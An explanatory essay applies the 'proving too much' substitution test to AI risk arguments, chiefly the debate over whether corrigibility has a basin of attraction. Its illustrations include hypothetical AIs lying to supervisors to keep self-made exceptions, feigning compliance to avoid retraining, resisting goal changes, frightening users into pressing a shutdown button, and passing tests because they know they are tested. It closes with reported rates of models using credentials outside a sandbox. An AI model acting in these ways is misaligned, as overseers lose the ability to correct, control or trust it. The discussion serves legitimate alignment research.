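# Testing AI Risk Arguments by Substituting Other Properties

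## What it means for an argument to prove too much

The substitution test checks an argument by replacing one of its terms, leaving the rest alone, and asking whether the same reasoning then proves something false. People who argue about AI risk do this all the time, often in a single sentence. For instance, some writers reason that because AI is doing harm now, nobody needs to worry about what it might do later. In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replaced AI with climate change. The argument then says that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine and global instability by 2100. Almost no one would accept that. If the reasoning is the same, something must be wrong with it in the AI case too.

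The standard defence against the test is to argue that the two cases differ, and it can succeed. Eugene Norman, a reader of the blog, argued that climate change now and climate change in 2100 are one process at two stages, whereas today's narrow AI is not certain to lead to superintelligence (AI far more able than any human). But if he is right, the reason not to worry is that narrow AI leads nowhere dangerous, and the argument no longer depends on the present harms.

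An argument proves too much when its reasoning, if it were good, would also establish a conclusion known to be false. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, calls the argument under attack the target argument and the copy with a new term the parallel argument. The new term is the substitute. The template is what the two arguments share, which is the target argument with a blank where the replaced term stood. In logic, a template plus a rule for filling it is called a schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Schema* (2004) gives an example of the kind of rule that matters most for the test: if a blank occurs twice, the same term goes in both places. A relevant difference is a feature that only one of the two terms has and on which the force of the argument depends.

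### Gaunilo's island

The best-known case is from the eleventh century. Anselm, a monk who later became Archbishop of Canterbury, had argued that God must exist because God is by definition the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Written as a template, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of the greatest conceivable ____.
2. A ____ that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
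3. So if the greatest conceivable ____ existed only in the mind, we could conceive of a greater one, which is a contradiction.
4. So the greatest conceivable ____ exists in reality.

With "being" in the blank, line 4 is the claim that God exists, but with "island" it is the claim that a perfect island exists, which nobody believes.

The island comes from *In Behalf of the Fool*, a reply to Anselm by Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier. In his version, the "lost island" is richer than the Islands of the Blest and more excellent than all other lands, though he did not quite call it the greatest island conceivable. Gaunilo wrote that if a man tried to prove to him in this way that the island was real, he would think the man was joking, or else would not know which of them was the greater fool.

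*Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, a page of notes from the University of Notre Dame, summarizes the logic of the reply. If Anselm's proof were sound, we could give a sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. We cannot, so Anselm's proof is not sound. A defender of Anselm can either accept that the island exists or deny the first premise and say that the reasoning works for God but fails for islands.

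Anselm took the second way. He promised that if anyone could find anything else that fitted his reasoning, he would find the lost island and hand it over, "not to be lost again". He argued that we can conceive of anything that could exist but does not as having a beginning, and that we cannot conceive of the greatest possible being that way. An island plainly could have a beginning, so this may be a relevant difference between the two cases. But the four lines above do not mention beginnings. If beginnings matter, the original argument was missing a premise, as Gaunilo's island showed.

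### Where the phrase comes from

Gaunilo used the method without naming it. By the nineteenth century, the phrase "proving too much" was common enough that English handbooks of logic and rhetoric explained it to students. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836), the logician and Anglican archbishop Richard Whately wrote that people "usually" used the phrase when an argument proves, besides its intended conclusion, another that is plainly inadmissible. His example was a Dr. Campbell's argument that every correct syllogism is worthless because it assumes what it sets out to prove. Whately pointed out that the same complaint applies to all reasoning, including Campbell's own.

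A few lines later Whately considered the principle that no testimony can establish a fact that conflicts with our experience. By that principle, an Eastern prince who had never seen ice was right to dismiss reports of it as lies. But the prince was wrong, so the principle is unsound. Whately had also published a pamphlet built on one substitution. Sceptics of his day raised historical objections to Scripture, and he set out to show that similar objections, and more plausible ones, would count against every accepted account of Napoleon Bonaparte.

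Whately wrote that the method is so popular because it is hard to explain to people who have never studied logic exactly what is wrong with an argument, but they can easily see that it resembles another with an absurd conclusion.

James William Gilbart's *Logic for the Million*, which Mizrahi dates to 1857, has much the same definition, but Gilbart was clearer than Whately about how to answer the charge. He considered the arguments against closing provincial post offices on Sundays. If they are good, he reasoned, they also show that London's post office should open on Sundays, and the only way to resist this conclusion is to find a relevant difference, some circumstance in the country that does not apply to London. The American professor Henry Coppée gave the fault a short section in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1859). Philosophers seem to have written little about it since. Mizrahi found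 very little on the charge, most of it from the nineteenth century.

Alexander's short 2013 Slate Star Codex post, *Proving Too Much*, did much to popularize the phrase among people who discuss AI risk. His first example was the claim that you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander wrote that he had argued this way for years and had only recently learned that the method had a name. He liked its speed. A bad argument can win a debate if refuting it takes longer than the opponent has, and a good substitution takes almost no time. He described refuting a dense argument about abortion and the Golden Rule in about five seconds, without having to settle what it means to will something or what anyone owes to people who don't exist yet.

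The post's first sentence did not separate the fallacy from the act of pointing it out. Alexander clarified in the comments that the fallacy is having an argument that proves too much, and the technique is noticing that someone has one. Other commenters were warier of the technique. Oscar Cunningham observed that it shows an argument is flawed without locating the flaw. Another commenter, komponisto, found it uncharitable. He wrote that the honest reply to a charge of proving too much is often a subtle distinction between the two cases, which looks like an excuse to an audience. His objection seems to me the more serious one for AI risk, where people substitute technical properties whose differences are easy to miss.

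### Losing the argument and keeping the conclusion

The test can show that an argument is flawed, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Gaunilo, for example, believed in God. He praised the rest of Anselm's book and asked only for a better proof of its opening claim, and Anselm addressed him as a Catholic speaking on behalf of the fool.

An argument can prove too much even when its conclusion is true, as Coppée's own illustration shows, perhaps more clearly than he intended. Someone hears that a master beat a slave to death and concludes that any system which allows this is evil. Coppée replied that husbands have also beaten wives to death, so by the same reasoning we should object to marriage. His objection defeats only the argument that a single killing condemns the whole institution. Slavery is still evil, and a commenter on Slate Star Codex, discussing a version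 of this example, gave the better argument that slavery is wrong because it traps people where others can beat them and they cannot leave. Marriage need not have that feature, so this argument does not condemn marriage as well.

Whately held that an argument someone has satisfactorily answered "ought merely to go for nothing", and so should not count as evidence for the other side. He thought people easily forget this because they assume that the arguments they have just heard refuted were the only ones anybody could give. The implications of a particular failure also depend on what went wrong, and Mizrahi uses this to distinguish three readings of the charge that an argument proves too much.

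### The terms that go in the blank

Most arguments about AI risk concern neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. They give the network an example, measure how badly it did, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat.

The loss function measures how badly the model did, and training lowers that number. If a language model predicting the next word after "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, a common loss function scores that as −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The loss rises as the model gives the correct word less probability, so a confident wrong answer gets a high loss.

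Gradient descent is the usual method of adjustment. For each weight, the computer works out the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves the weight a small step the other way, so that

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope).

With a weight of 5, a slope of 4 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 4.6. Training updates every other weight in the same way at the same time, and a large language model repeats this process over trillions of words.

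Generalization is how a system behaves in situations it did not encounter in training. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs generalizes well if it correctly labels new ones. Good generalization doesn't have to resemble the human kind. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives the example of image models, which misclassify adversarial examples, images altered to mislead them that would not mislead a person. It doesn't follow that these models are too unreliable to use.

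*Counting arguments and AI*, by segyges, discusses critics who argued that no machine learning system could do better than chance at conversation, because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, far too many to learn. Chatbots hold conversations every day, so this argument has a false conclusion even without substituting another property. According to segyges, the mistake is to treat the possibilities as unrelated. Nearly all of them are nonsense that no algorithm would produce, and the sensible ones resemble each other, so a system that learns some of them also learns something about the others.

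The remaining terms are properties that a system can have more or less of, and they are the usual candidates for the blank.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge of it. Suppose a system is halfway through reorganizing a company's files when an engineer tells it to stop. A corrigible system stops, reports what it has already changed, and lets her edit its instructions. A system that finishes first because it is sure it is right is not corrigible, even if it does the job well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms defends an extreme version, in which the only safe general AI is one that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be.

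Capability is how well a system can accomplish tasks, whatever their purpose. Finding a security hole in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the hospital wants to repair the hole or a thief wants to use it.

Goal-directedness is the tendency to choose actions for their outcomes, across varied situations. A navigation app has a little of it, because it finds another route to the same address when a road closes, while a pocket calculator has none.

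Riskiness is a system's tendency to cause serious harm, and it need not rise with capability. A brilliant chess engine endangers nobody, but a crude program that sets the dose on an insulin pump could kill someone.

The last term, "basin of attraction", comes from the mathematics of changing systems. It means the set of starting points from which a system moves to, or returns to, a given state. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged. If it is released outside the rim, it ends up somewhere else, so the rim is the edge of the basin. An AI system moves in this sense when training or its own learning changes it, and the state it moves to might be "corrigible". If that state had a wide basin, developers could get corrigibility slightly wrong and the system would still settle into it. AI safety researchers disagreed in 2020 about whether any such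 basin exists.

### The five steps

1. Write the template. State the target argument in full and put a blank wherever the term in question occurs.
2. Choose the substitute. It has to fit every blank, and the conclusion it gives has to be one that people on both sides know to be false.
3. Check that the premises hold for both terms. If a premise is true of the original and false of the substitute, that is a relevant difference, and the target argument is safe from this substitute.
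4. Check the inference. See whether the conclusion follows from the premises in the same way in both arguments, or whether the target argument relies on something it left unstated.
5. Weigh the result. Decide how much of the target argument is left, and what other reasons there are to believe its conclusion.

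## Writing the argument with a blank and choosing what to put in it

In 2020, several AI safety researchers debated a claim, made three years earlier, that corrigibility would last in an AI system that keeps changing. One of them, Rohin Shah, answered an argument against the claim by replacing corrigibility with other properties, so the exchange is a good example of the first two steps.

### Christiano's basin

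In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano used "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction and shutdown, and also helps its overseer find out whether she built the right system, keeps her informed, and leaves her in control of her resources. He claimed that a sufficiently corrigible system tends to become more corrigible over time, so corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction and developers only need to get close.

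His argument concerns AI systems that help design their successors. Most agents would want the successor to share their own preferences, so if the first system has a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants, the next one inherits the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible system wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences, and even if it knows them only roughly, it can tell that she would like the next system to know them better. If it wrongly believed that she likes short reports, it would build a successor that checks with her, which would reveal the mistake, whereas an agent that simply valued short reports would build another agent that values them.

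Christiano thought of building safe AI as something like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where slips tend to correct themselves. On the view he opposed, it is like walking along a balance beam, where any slip is a fall. He granted that some small changes to a mind would cause such a fall, and he wanted developers to design systems whose likely changes would all correct themselves.

The basin claim combines two ideas, which a commenter called Vaniver separated in the 2020 discussion:

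- The stability claim: a corrigible system stays corrigible, because it notices and corrects its own errors.
- The repair claim: a partly corrigible system helps its overseers to make it more corrigible.

The stability claim could be true even if the repair claim is false. A system might preserve whatever version of corrigibility it started with, including any flaws.

Another commenter gave a simple case of repair. If an AI follows instructions only when asked politely, its owner can politely ask it to turn itself into one that follows all instructions. Steven Byrnes, the researcher who had started the discussion, offered a harder case, a system that does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it doesn't want to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, because the frogs will almost never come up. But the system will work against the supervisor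 if she tries to remove the exception, so it is still outside the basin.

People still argue about the repair claim. Max Harms's *0. CAST* (2024) restates it, arguing that almost-corrigible AIs should help rather than resist when their creators modify them, because they do not protect their own goals. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) answers with an analogy to shipbuilders who test a new cargo ship on a lake and fix every leak they find. The ship then has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake tests stop revealing faults long before it is ready for that. The author expects developers to run out of visible flaws in the same way, even with the AI's honest help, because the AI is also guessing how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

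Byrnes's argument was about stability. Shah thought it could not refute the repair claim, because that claim is about changes the AI itself chooses. He pointed out that most ways of handling a glass would break it, but nobody would conclude that every glass in his house is broken. Byrnes agreed that the distinction was helpful and confirmed that he doubted corrigibility was stable at all.

### A million conditions

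Byrnes described himself at the time as a newcomer trying to understand Christiano's proposals. He asked readers to imagine a corrigible algorithm X, perhaps a neural network with a million weights. Each weight is one dimension along which X can change, so X is a point in a million-dimensional space. For corrigibility to be a broad basin of attraction, he argued, all of the following must be true:

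- Whenever X drifts away from corrigibility along dimension 1, something pulls it back,
- AND whenever X drifts away from corrigibility along dimension 2, something pulls it back,
- AND so on, up to dimension 1,000,000.

Each AND makes the claim stronger and so less likely, and a claim with a million of them seems very unlikely. Byrnes added that this intuitive argument might be misleading.

He also sketched what a bad direction might look like. Moving X along dimension 852 could damage its understanding of what it means for people to want something. Dimension 95,102 might do the same to its grasp of human communication norms, and dimension 150,325 to its ability to monitor itself. Then he combined them into a single move:

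(n₈₅₂ + n₉₅₁₀₂ + n₁₅₀₃₂₅) / √3

Each n here is a step of length 1 along its dimension. Three such steps at right angles cover a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so dividing by √3 makes the total 1 again. Each faculty is therefore disrupted less, by about 0.58, but all three are disrupted at once, including the self-monitoring that might have caught the other two problems. Byrnes thought it wasn't obvious that X would still return to corrigibility. A system that could recover from each of the million changes separately might not recover from some of the combinations, so the full list of conditions is longer than a million.

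In the comments, Byrnes told a story in which a corrigible system drifts away from corrigibility and doesn't return. The system keeps reading psychology to serve its supervisor better. It realizes how deeply she cares about her best friend and, because it tends to adopt her attitudes, starts to care about the friend too. So it resolves to do whatever the supervisor wants unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. The exception makes no difference today, but the system is no longer corrigible. If she ordered it to drop the exception, it would keep it and lie to her. Byrnes admitted that the story was made up and anthropomorphic, and said he was telling it only because the case for the basin seemed to rest on such a story as well.

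The story fills a gap in the million-part argument. Christiano had claimed only that a well-designed system would recover from *probable* errors, but by Byrnes's list, it must recover from every possible one. If learning never went in any of the fatal directions, their existence would not contradict Christiano's claim. Byrnes therefore needs some of them to be likely, and a helpful AI certainly might study psychology.

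In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes is still sceptical of IDA, the set of training methods Christiano proposed, but thinks there may be some value in the kind of agent those methods were supposed to produce. Such an agent judges each plan by whether its supervisor, as she is now, would approve. It would reject a plan to brainwash her into approving, because she would hate the idea today. This check is at least a candidate for what might correct a system that starts to go wrong.

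### The template and two ways to spoil it

With a blank in place of corrigibility, Byrnes's argument goes like this:

1. Algorithm X has ____, and X will keep changing along a million dimensions.
2. X will keep its ____ only if something pulls it back whenever it drifts away from ____ along dimension 1, AND along dimension 2, AND so on to dimension 1,000,000.
3. Any of these conditions might fail, and each one added makes it less likely that they all hold.
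4. So X will very probably not keep its ____.

Byrnes concluded that corrigibility is probably not a broad basin of attraction. Line 4 states what that would mean for a system that keeps changing for long enough.

None of the four lines depends on what corrigibility is, so it is fair to replace the word with a blank. The test fails when an argument relies on the meaning of the word being replaced. For example, "Tom is a bachelor, so Tom has no wife" relies on the meaning of "bachelor". If we replace "bachelor" with "plumber", the conclusion no longer follows, but that doesn't show anything wrong with the original argument.

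We could make the same substitution in Christiano's argument for a basin of attraction around corrigibility. A system that loved paperclips would build a successor that loves paperclips, just as a corrigible system would build one that shares its overseer's preferences. This is no problem for Christiano, because deferring to the overseer is part of what he meant by "corrigible". *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values have such a basin. Christiano's claim could still be true if they don't. He had already said that an agent with a distorted copy of someone's preferences would tend to pass the distortion on.

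Another easy mistake is to replace "is unlikely to persist" with "is unlikely to arise". Something that doesn't last can still arise easily, as soap bubbles do. Byrnes started from an algorithm that was already corrigible, so his argument is about persistence. When Shah first substituted riskiness, he kept the premises about drifting and being pulled back, but concluded that AI systems are unlikely to be risky at all. Those premises support only the conclusion that a risky system is unlikely to stay risky.

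Shah could close the gap by adding the premise that AI systems change throughout training, so a property that doesn't persist probably won't be there at the end. Without this premise, people can answer the argument with the wrong kind of example. A system that was capable even briefly would refute the claim that capability cannot arise, but only a system that stayed capable while it changed would refute the claim that capability cannot persist.

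### What to put in the blank

A parallel argument counts against its target only if people can see that its conclusion is false. In this case, that means they can see that systems do keep the substituted property. A good substitute therefore meets three criteria:

1. We know this fact independently of the dispute.
2. Both sides accept it.
3. We can state the premises for the new property without changing what any of the words mean.

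A substitute can meet the first criterion and fail the second. Europeans knew that ice existed, but an argument that relied on ice would not have persuaded Whately's Eastern prince.

Shah first chose **riskiness**. The template then yields the conclusion that a risky AI system will very probably not stay risky. But people in the wider debate disagree about how risky AI will be, so nobody can treat this conclusion as known to be false. Someone who expects AI to be safe might welcome it. Byrnes, who worries about AI, largely accepted it too. He replied that a risky system might become more or less risky as it learned, and that he had no idea which.

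Shah noticed a different weakness himself. If most algorithms are risky, X can stay risky with nothing to pull it back, because when it drifts away from one risky algorithm it will probably arrive at another. Line 2 would then be false for riskiness, though it might well be true for corrigibility if corrigible algorithms are rare. Shah disagreed that most algorithms are risky, but he didn't think the position was crazy.

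So Shah turned in the same comment to **intelligence**, where this reply does not work. Most algorithms are not intelligent. For example, a language model with random weights produces gibberish. An intelligent system is more like an oasis, which a traveller can easily wander out of. Shah asked whether the argument also proves that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is impossible.

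**Incorrigibility** came up later in the discussion. With this in the blank, the template concludes that an incorrigible system will very probably not stay incorrigible. That seems to contradict Byrnes's original conclusion, but it depends on whether the claims are about arising or persisting. If every system that is not corrigible counts as incorrigible, the probabilities of the two arising add up to 1, so they can't both be very unlikely to arise. They can both be unlikely to persist, since a system might drift out of corrigibility and later drift back in. Byrnes readily accepted that incorrigibility might drift too. If corrigible algorithms are rare, though, incorrigibility is another case like the Sahara example.

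**Goal-directedness**, which Shah mentioned alongside it, is a better substitute. The parallel conclusion is that a goal-directed system will very probably not stay goal-directed. People are a clear counterexample, since they keep choosing actions for their outcomes through decades of learning. But goal-directedness does less well on the third criterion, because having goals is different from having a particular goal. A student who gives up medicine for music is as goal-directed as before. Corrigibility is more like the particular goal. A system that stops deferring to its overseer and starts protecting her friend still has goals, but it has lost its corrigibility. Byrnes had this sort of change in mind when he wrote that he badly wanted to still care about reducing suffering in ten years and had no idea how to guarantee it.

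Shah also asked why the argument would not show that AI systems are extremely unlikely to be powerful. The word is ambiguous, since a powerful system might be skilled or might control a lot of money and machinery. Capability covers what Shah needed from both "intelligent" and "powerful", and is easier to check.

With capability in the blank, line 4 is the claim that a capable system will very probably not stay capable as it changes. This is false. A language model becomes more capable as training repeatedly changes its weights. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, and it can still write essays and computer programs afterwards. Byrnes would not dispute this, since he had given GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example of a system that keeps getting better at prediction as it changes. So capability easily meets the first two criteria.

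The third is harder to judge. Byrnes's sample dimensions apply reasonably well to capability, because a system that misunderstood what people want, misread how they communicate and failed to monitor itself would be worse at most jobs, as well as less corrigible. But line 2 doesn't specify what pulls the system back. For capability, training can do this, because it scores the system on performance. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write a loss function for corrigibility, so in that case the system would have to pull itself back.

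## Checking whether the premises hold for both properties

If training preserves capability but nothing preserves corrigibility, the two properties differ in a relevant way: Shah's parallel argument has a false premise and so doesn't refute the target argument. Whether Byrnes found such a difference depends on what a loss function can measure.

### What a loss function can hold in place

Byrnes began by arguing that when an algorithm changes, whether because it is learning or reflecting or because training is editing its weights, we can't assume by default that it will keep a property it had before. We need a positive reason to expect that, and one good reason is that training rewards the property.

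Prediction is the clearest case. If a change along any dimension makes a language model's predictions worse, the loss goes up and later updates counteract the change. Byrnes therefore accepted that a predictive system will keep getting better at prediction, however many dimensions it has.

He thought the same reply worked for power, because a loss function can reward a system for earning as much money as possible. It also works for goal-directedness, though less directly. A loss function doesn't measure whether a system chooses its actions for their outcomes, but it can measure whether the system achieves goals, and a system that doesn't aim at anything will achieve few. Byrnes wrote that you can keep a system goal-directed while making it more powerful just by training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results.

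Corrigibility is harder. Byrnes pointed out that under any ordinary loss function, a corrigible system and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, and so get the same score. Suppose an engineer tells a system to stop 100 times during training, and the loss is the fraction of times it carries on. One system stops because she told it to. Another wants to finish its own project, but stops because it has worked out that engineers retrain systems that carry on. Both have a loss of 0, the lowest possible, so there is no gradient to push the second system towards becoming the first.

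Training can reach one system far more easily than another with the same loss, so equal losses don't show that training will produce the deceptive system. But if a system does stay corrigible, something other than the loss must be responsible.

Byrnes made one exception. He would accept that a system trained against a perfect "corrigibility-meter" would become and stay corrigible, even with billions of dimensions. The meter would have to use the system's internals to determine why it acted as it did. Byrnes said he had no idea how to write such a loss function, and that it would be a huge step forward if someone did.

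Without a meter, the system has to monitor itself. It has to understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and know its own workings well enough to notice when it is becoming less so. The changes it needs to catch can also damage these abilities. For example, a system that has started to misunderstand corrigibility will check itself against its mistaken understanding and find nothing wrong.

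He also applied the rule to Shah's other substitutes. He knew of no loss function that captured riskiness or incorrigibility, so he expected both to drift. The drift might reverse suddenly after a trillion steps because of what he called an ontological crisis, a change in a system's basic concepts that makes it unclear what the system's old goals refer to.

### Corrigibility as a means to helping

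Shah thought Byrnes was applying a looser standard to power and goal-directedness than to corrigibility. If those two count as trainable because they are "upstream" of achieving goals, he replied, then corrigibility should count too, because it is upstream of effectively helping the user. An assistant that won't accept correction will often do the wrong thing, so training it to help should also make it corrigible.

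This works only if losing the property would make the measured results worse. A delivery robot that stopped choosing turns based on where they lead would deliver fewer parcels, and its loss would rise. But an assistant can become incorrigible without becoming less helpful in training. For example, the supervisor of Byrnes's frog-protecting system would rate it highly until she tried to remove the exception.

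Shah's reply is partly right. Training for helpfulness encourages much of what a corrigible system does from day to day, such as asking what its user meant and admitting mistakes, because users notice when it doesn't. But it encourages corrigible behavior least in the rare cases where the system's aims conflict with its overseer's, which are the cases people want corrigibility for.

### The friend and the money-maker

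Byrnes's story about the supervisor's best friend shows how a self-monitoring system might fail without noticing a fault. The AI adopts its supervisor's attitudes, possibly because developers trained it to do so on purpose, and comes to care about the friend without deciding to. A book on consciousness strengthens this feeling by arguing that when the supervisor empathizes with her friend, there is a little shadow of the friend inside her brain. By the time the AI makes an exception for the friend, it no longer wants to be corrected about this.

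On Shah's reading, the AI in this story goes wrong because it falsely believes that the supervisor will always want her friend protected. But a false belief can undermine any goal. He imagined an AI trained to make money that decides it would earn more if it took intrinsic joy in its work. It modifies itself to feel that joy and ends up working constantly for no pay. Shah supported research on preventing this sort of drift, but he didn't think it was a reason to be more pessimistic about corrigibility than about other goals.

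Byrnes replied that the AI in his story has no false beliefs, but its goal has changed. It makes an exception to obeying the supervisor because it knows that she might stop loving her friend. If it were certain that she always would love her friend, it would have no reason to make the exception. Byrnes agreed that goal drift threatens every goal, but said he had raised it as an objection to corrigibility because he thought the basin of attraction was supposed to solve the problem.

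The loss-function reply works for the money-making AI only while training continues. If profit is the training score, an AI that works for free gets a very high loss, and the updates correct it. Once training is over and the AI is modifying itself, as in Shah's example, no score corrects it, and its goal of making money is as easily lost as corrigibility would be. This second case matters a good deal because Christiano's claim was partly about AIs that build their own successors.

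Even during training, a profit score rewards an AI for making money, whether or not it wants money. An AI that earned the same amount to pay for something else would score just as well. Capability is only what a system can do, so a score can preserve all of it. Corrigibility also depends on what the system is disposed to do when nobody is scoring it, which depends partly on why it acts as it does.

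Byrnes found a relevant difference between capability and corrigibility but, as Shah correctly said, not between corrigibility and other motives.

They also disagreed about whether greater intelligence would make an AI's goals stable. Shah usually thinks of unstable goals as a failure of capability, which should become rarer as systems improve. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will press one, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes answered that learning is different because nobody knows what a new idea will do to them until they have had it. He added that someone whose goals have changed doesn't want the old ones back. He also thought an AI might become smart enough to be dangerous before it is smart enough to keep its goals stable.

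He did suggest other things besides a loss function that could pull a system back. One was a monitor that never learns and can veto changes. He imagined storing a copy of his brain as it was in 2020, waking it every few years to inspect his later selves, and letting it undo anything it judged harmful.

### If good goals don't carry over, why does capability?

Byrnes and Shah were discussing whether a system keeps a property that it already has. There is a closely related dispute about whether training can carry a property into new situations at all. The pessimist's argument, with a blank, is roughly this:

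1. Training selects for ____ only in the situations that come up in training.
2. The situations that matter most will be very different from those.
3. So the system's ____ will probably fail when it matters most.

When the blank is filled with "good goals", this is one of the most common arguments for expecting AI to go badly, but its conclusion is false when the blank is filled with "capability". *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics, and nobody could have put the answers in the training data. A pessimist therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between good goals and capability.

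Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in separate 2022 essays that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. Suppose an AI designs bridges. If it is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down and it will discover the error, whether or not anyone is still training it. But if it wants to cover the country in bridges that nobody needs, the bridges will stand, and nothing will have gone wrong from the AI's point of view. So as AIs meet new situations, their beliefs and skills should keep converging on whatever works, while nothing comparable draws their goals towards what the developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that capabilities generalize further than alignment (having the goals that the developers intended).

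This adds a point missing from Byrnes's reply. His loss function protects capability only during training, but failed plans can correct an AI at any time.

The researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in a 2024 essay, saying that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. His main reason was that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Nearly everyone can tell that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be good, even though nobody knows how to make one. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing should likewise be able to predict what people would want in situations it can't yet handle.

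I think this is a good argument that AIs will *understand* human values in new situations. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence will care about what people want, not that it will understand it. Millidge's argument answers them only if training links what an AI understands about values to what it is motivated to do, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

### The case that intelligence works against corrigibility

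According to the 2022 argument, nothing holds good goals in place. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence undermines corrigibility, because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are sometimes obstacles. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason, and predict that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one or both.

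*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints a longer extract from the supplement. According to the extract, if developers trained a language model not to resist being modified and then made it much smarter, that behaviour would very probably not last, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible will expect fewer cubes if engineers give it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them.

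We can test this argument by replacing "not resisting modification" with "writing good French". The conclusion would then be that a model trained to write good French will probably lose that ability as it gets smarter, which is false. But the premise is also false, because hardly any goal gives an AI a reason to forget French, and some give it a reason to remember. So the substitution doesn't refute the argument, and this relevant difference between the two properties doesn't depend on loss functions.

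The supplement's second argument holds up less well than the first. It is that researchers have found corrigibility difficult to characterize even in simple models, which suggests it will be difficult to obtain. The main example is an AI with a shutdown button. Let U₁ be a score for following instructions and U₂ a score for shutting down cleanly. The AI should pursue U₁ until someone presses the button and U₂ afterwards, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it.

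No fixed weighting of U₁ and U₂ will keep the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed, because its expectations keep changing. Suppose we give the AI a combined score V, which equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the button and U₂ if somebody has. If the AI expects to get 10 from following instructions and 4 from shutting down, it gets more V if the button stays unpressed, so it has a reason to keep people away from it. We could multiply U₂ by 2.5, so that the AI expects 10 either way and is indifferent. But if its project then suffers a setback and it expects only 7 from carrying on, shutting down is still worth 10, so it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening the user.

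MIRI held workshops on the problem, and nobody came up with a really good idea. According to the supplement, though, the world has put far less effort into this than into string theory. The bigger weakness is the step from "hard to characterize" to "hard to obtain". Nobody has a compact mathematical description of good conversation either, yet training produces it. A defender can reply that people can recognize and score good conversation when they read it, but can't recognize a corrigible motive from the outside. That is fair, but it repeats Byrnes's point about loss functions, and the workshops add little to that point.

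### Whether the motives have to be exactly right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes this picture but accepts parts of it. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he grants that AIs built with current methods may well have strange motives, and that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to us. But he thinks developers need only an AI that follows instructions safely, not one of that kind, and that this leaves much more room for error.

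The titanium-cube argument assumes that the AI cares about how the future turns out, and so has a reason to protect its goal. Carlsmith hopes for AIs whose important motives apply to actions instead. An honest accountant, for example, doesn't calculate how refusing to falsify a record will affect the amount of fraud in the world before refusing. An AI that rejects certain actions in this way has much less reason to fight for control of its future goals. Carlsmith admits that an AI with even some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid.

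He also argues that models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human writing early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. An AI that knows what honesty is may still not be honest, but the concept is more likely to end up in its motives. This supplies the link missing from Millidge's argument, though Carlsmith offers it only as a probability.

His most useful claim for the substitution test is that people who worry about alignment often treat evidence inconsistently, taking a chatbot's bizarre behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard but not taking good behaviour in such situations as a sign that it is easy. He also thinks the good behaviour that developers have trained into current models carries over fairly well, though not perfectly, to new situations. If he is right, the conclusion of the pessimist's template is doubtful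 even with "good goals" in the blank.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* gives a reason to discount the good cases. When engineers find an AI misbehaving, the easiest remedy is to train it against examples of the misbehaviour. The behaviour goes away, but the engineers can't tell whether they have fixed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. More careful testing may not help if the AI is very capable, because passing a test of corrigibility isn't hard for an AI that knows it is being tested.

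The same worry applies much less to capability. A model may fake incompetence, but it can't fake the ability to prove a theorem, because one correct proof is enough to show that it has that ability. A model that has complied with a hundred shutdown requests, however, might still refuse the next one.

### What Anthropic and the UK government measured

Figures available by late 2026 bear on both parts of Byrnes's reply, the one about what training can reward and the one about motives. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported the results of a test by Anthropic. The company put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI can reach, and counted the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it.

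| Model | Scenarios with out-of-sandbox access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
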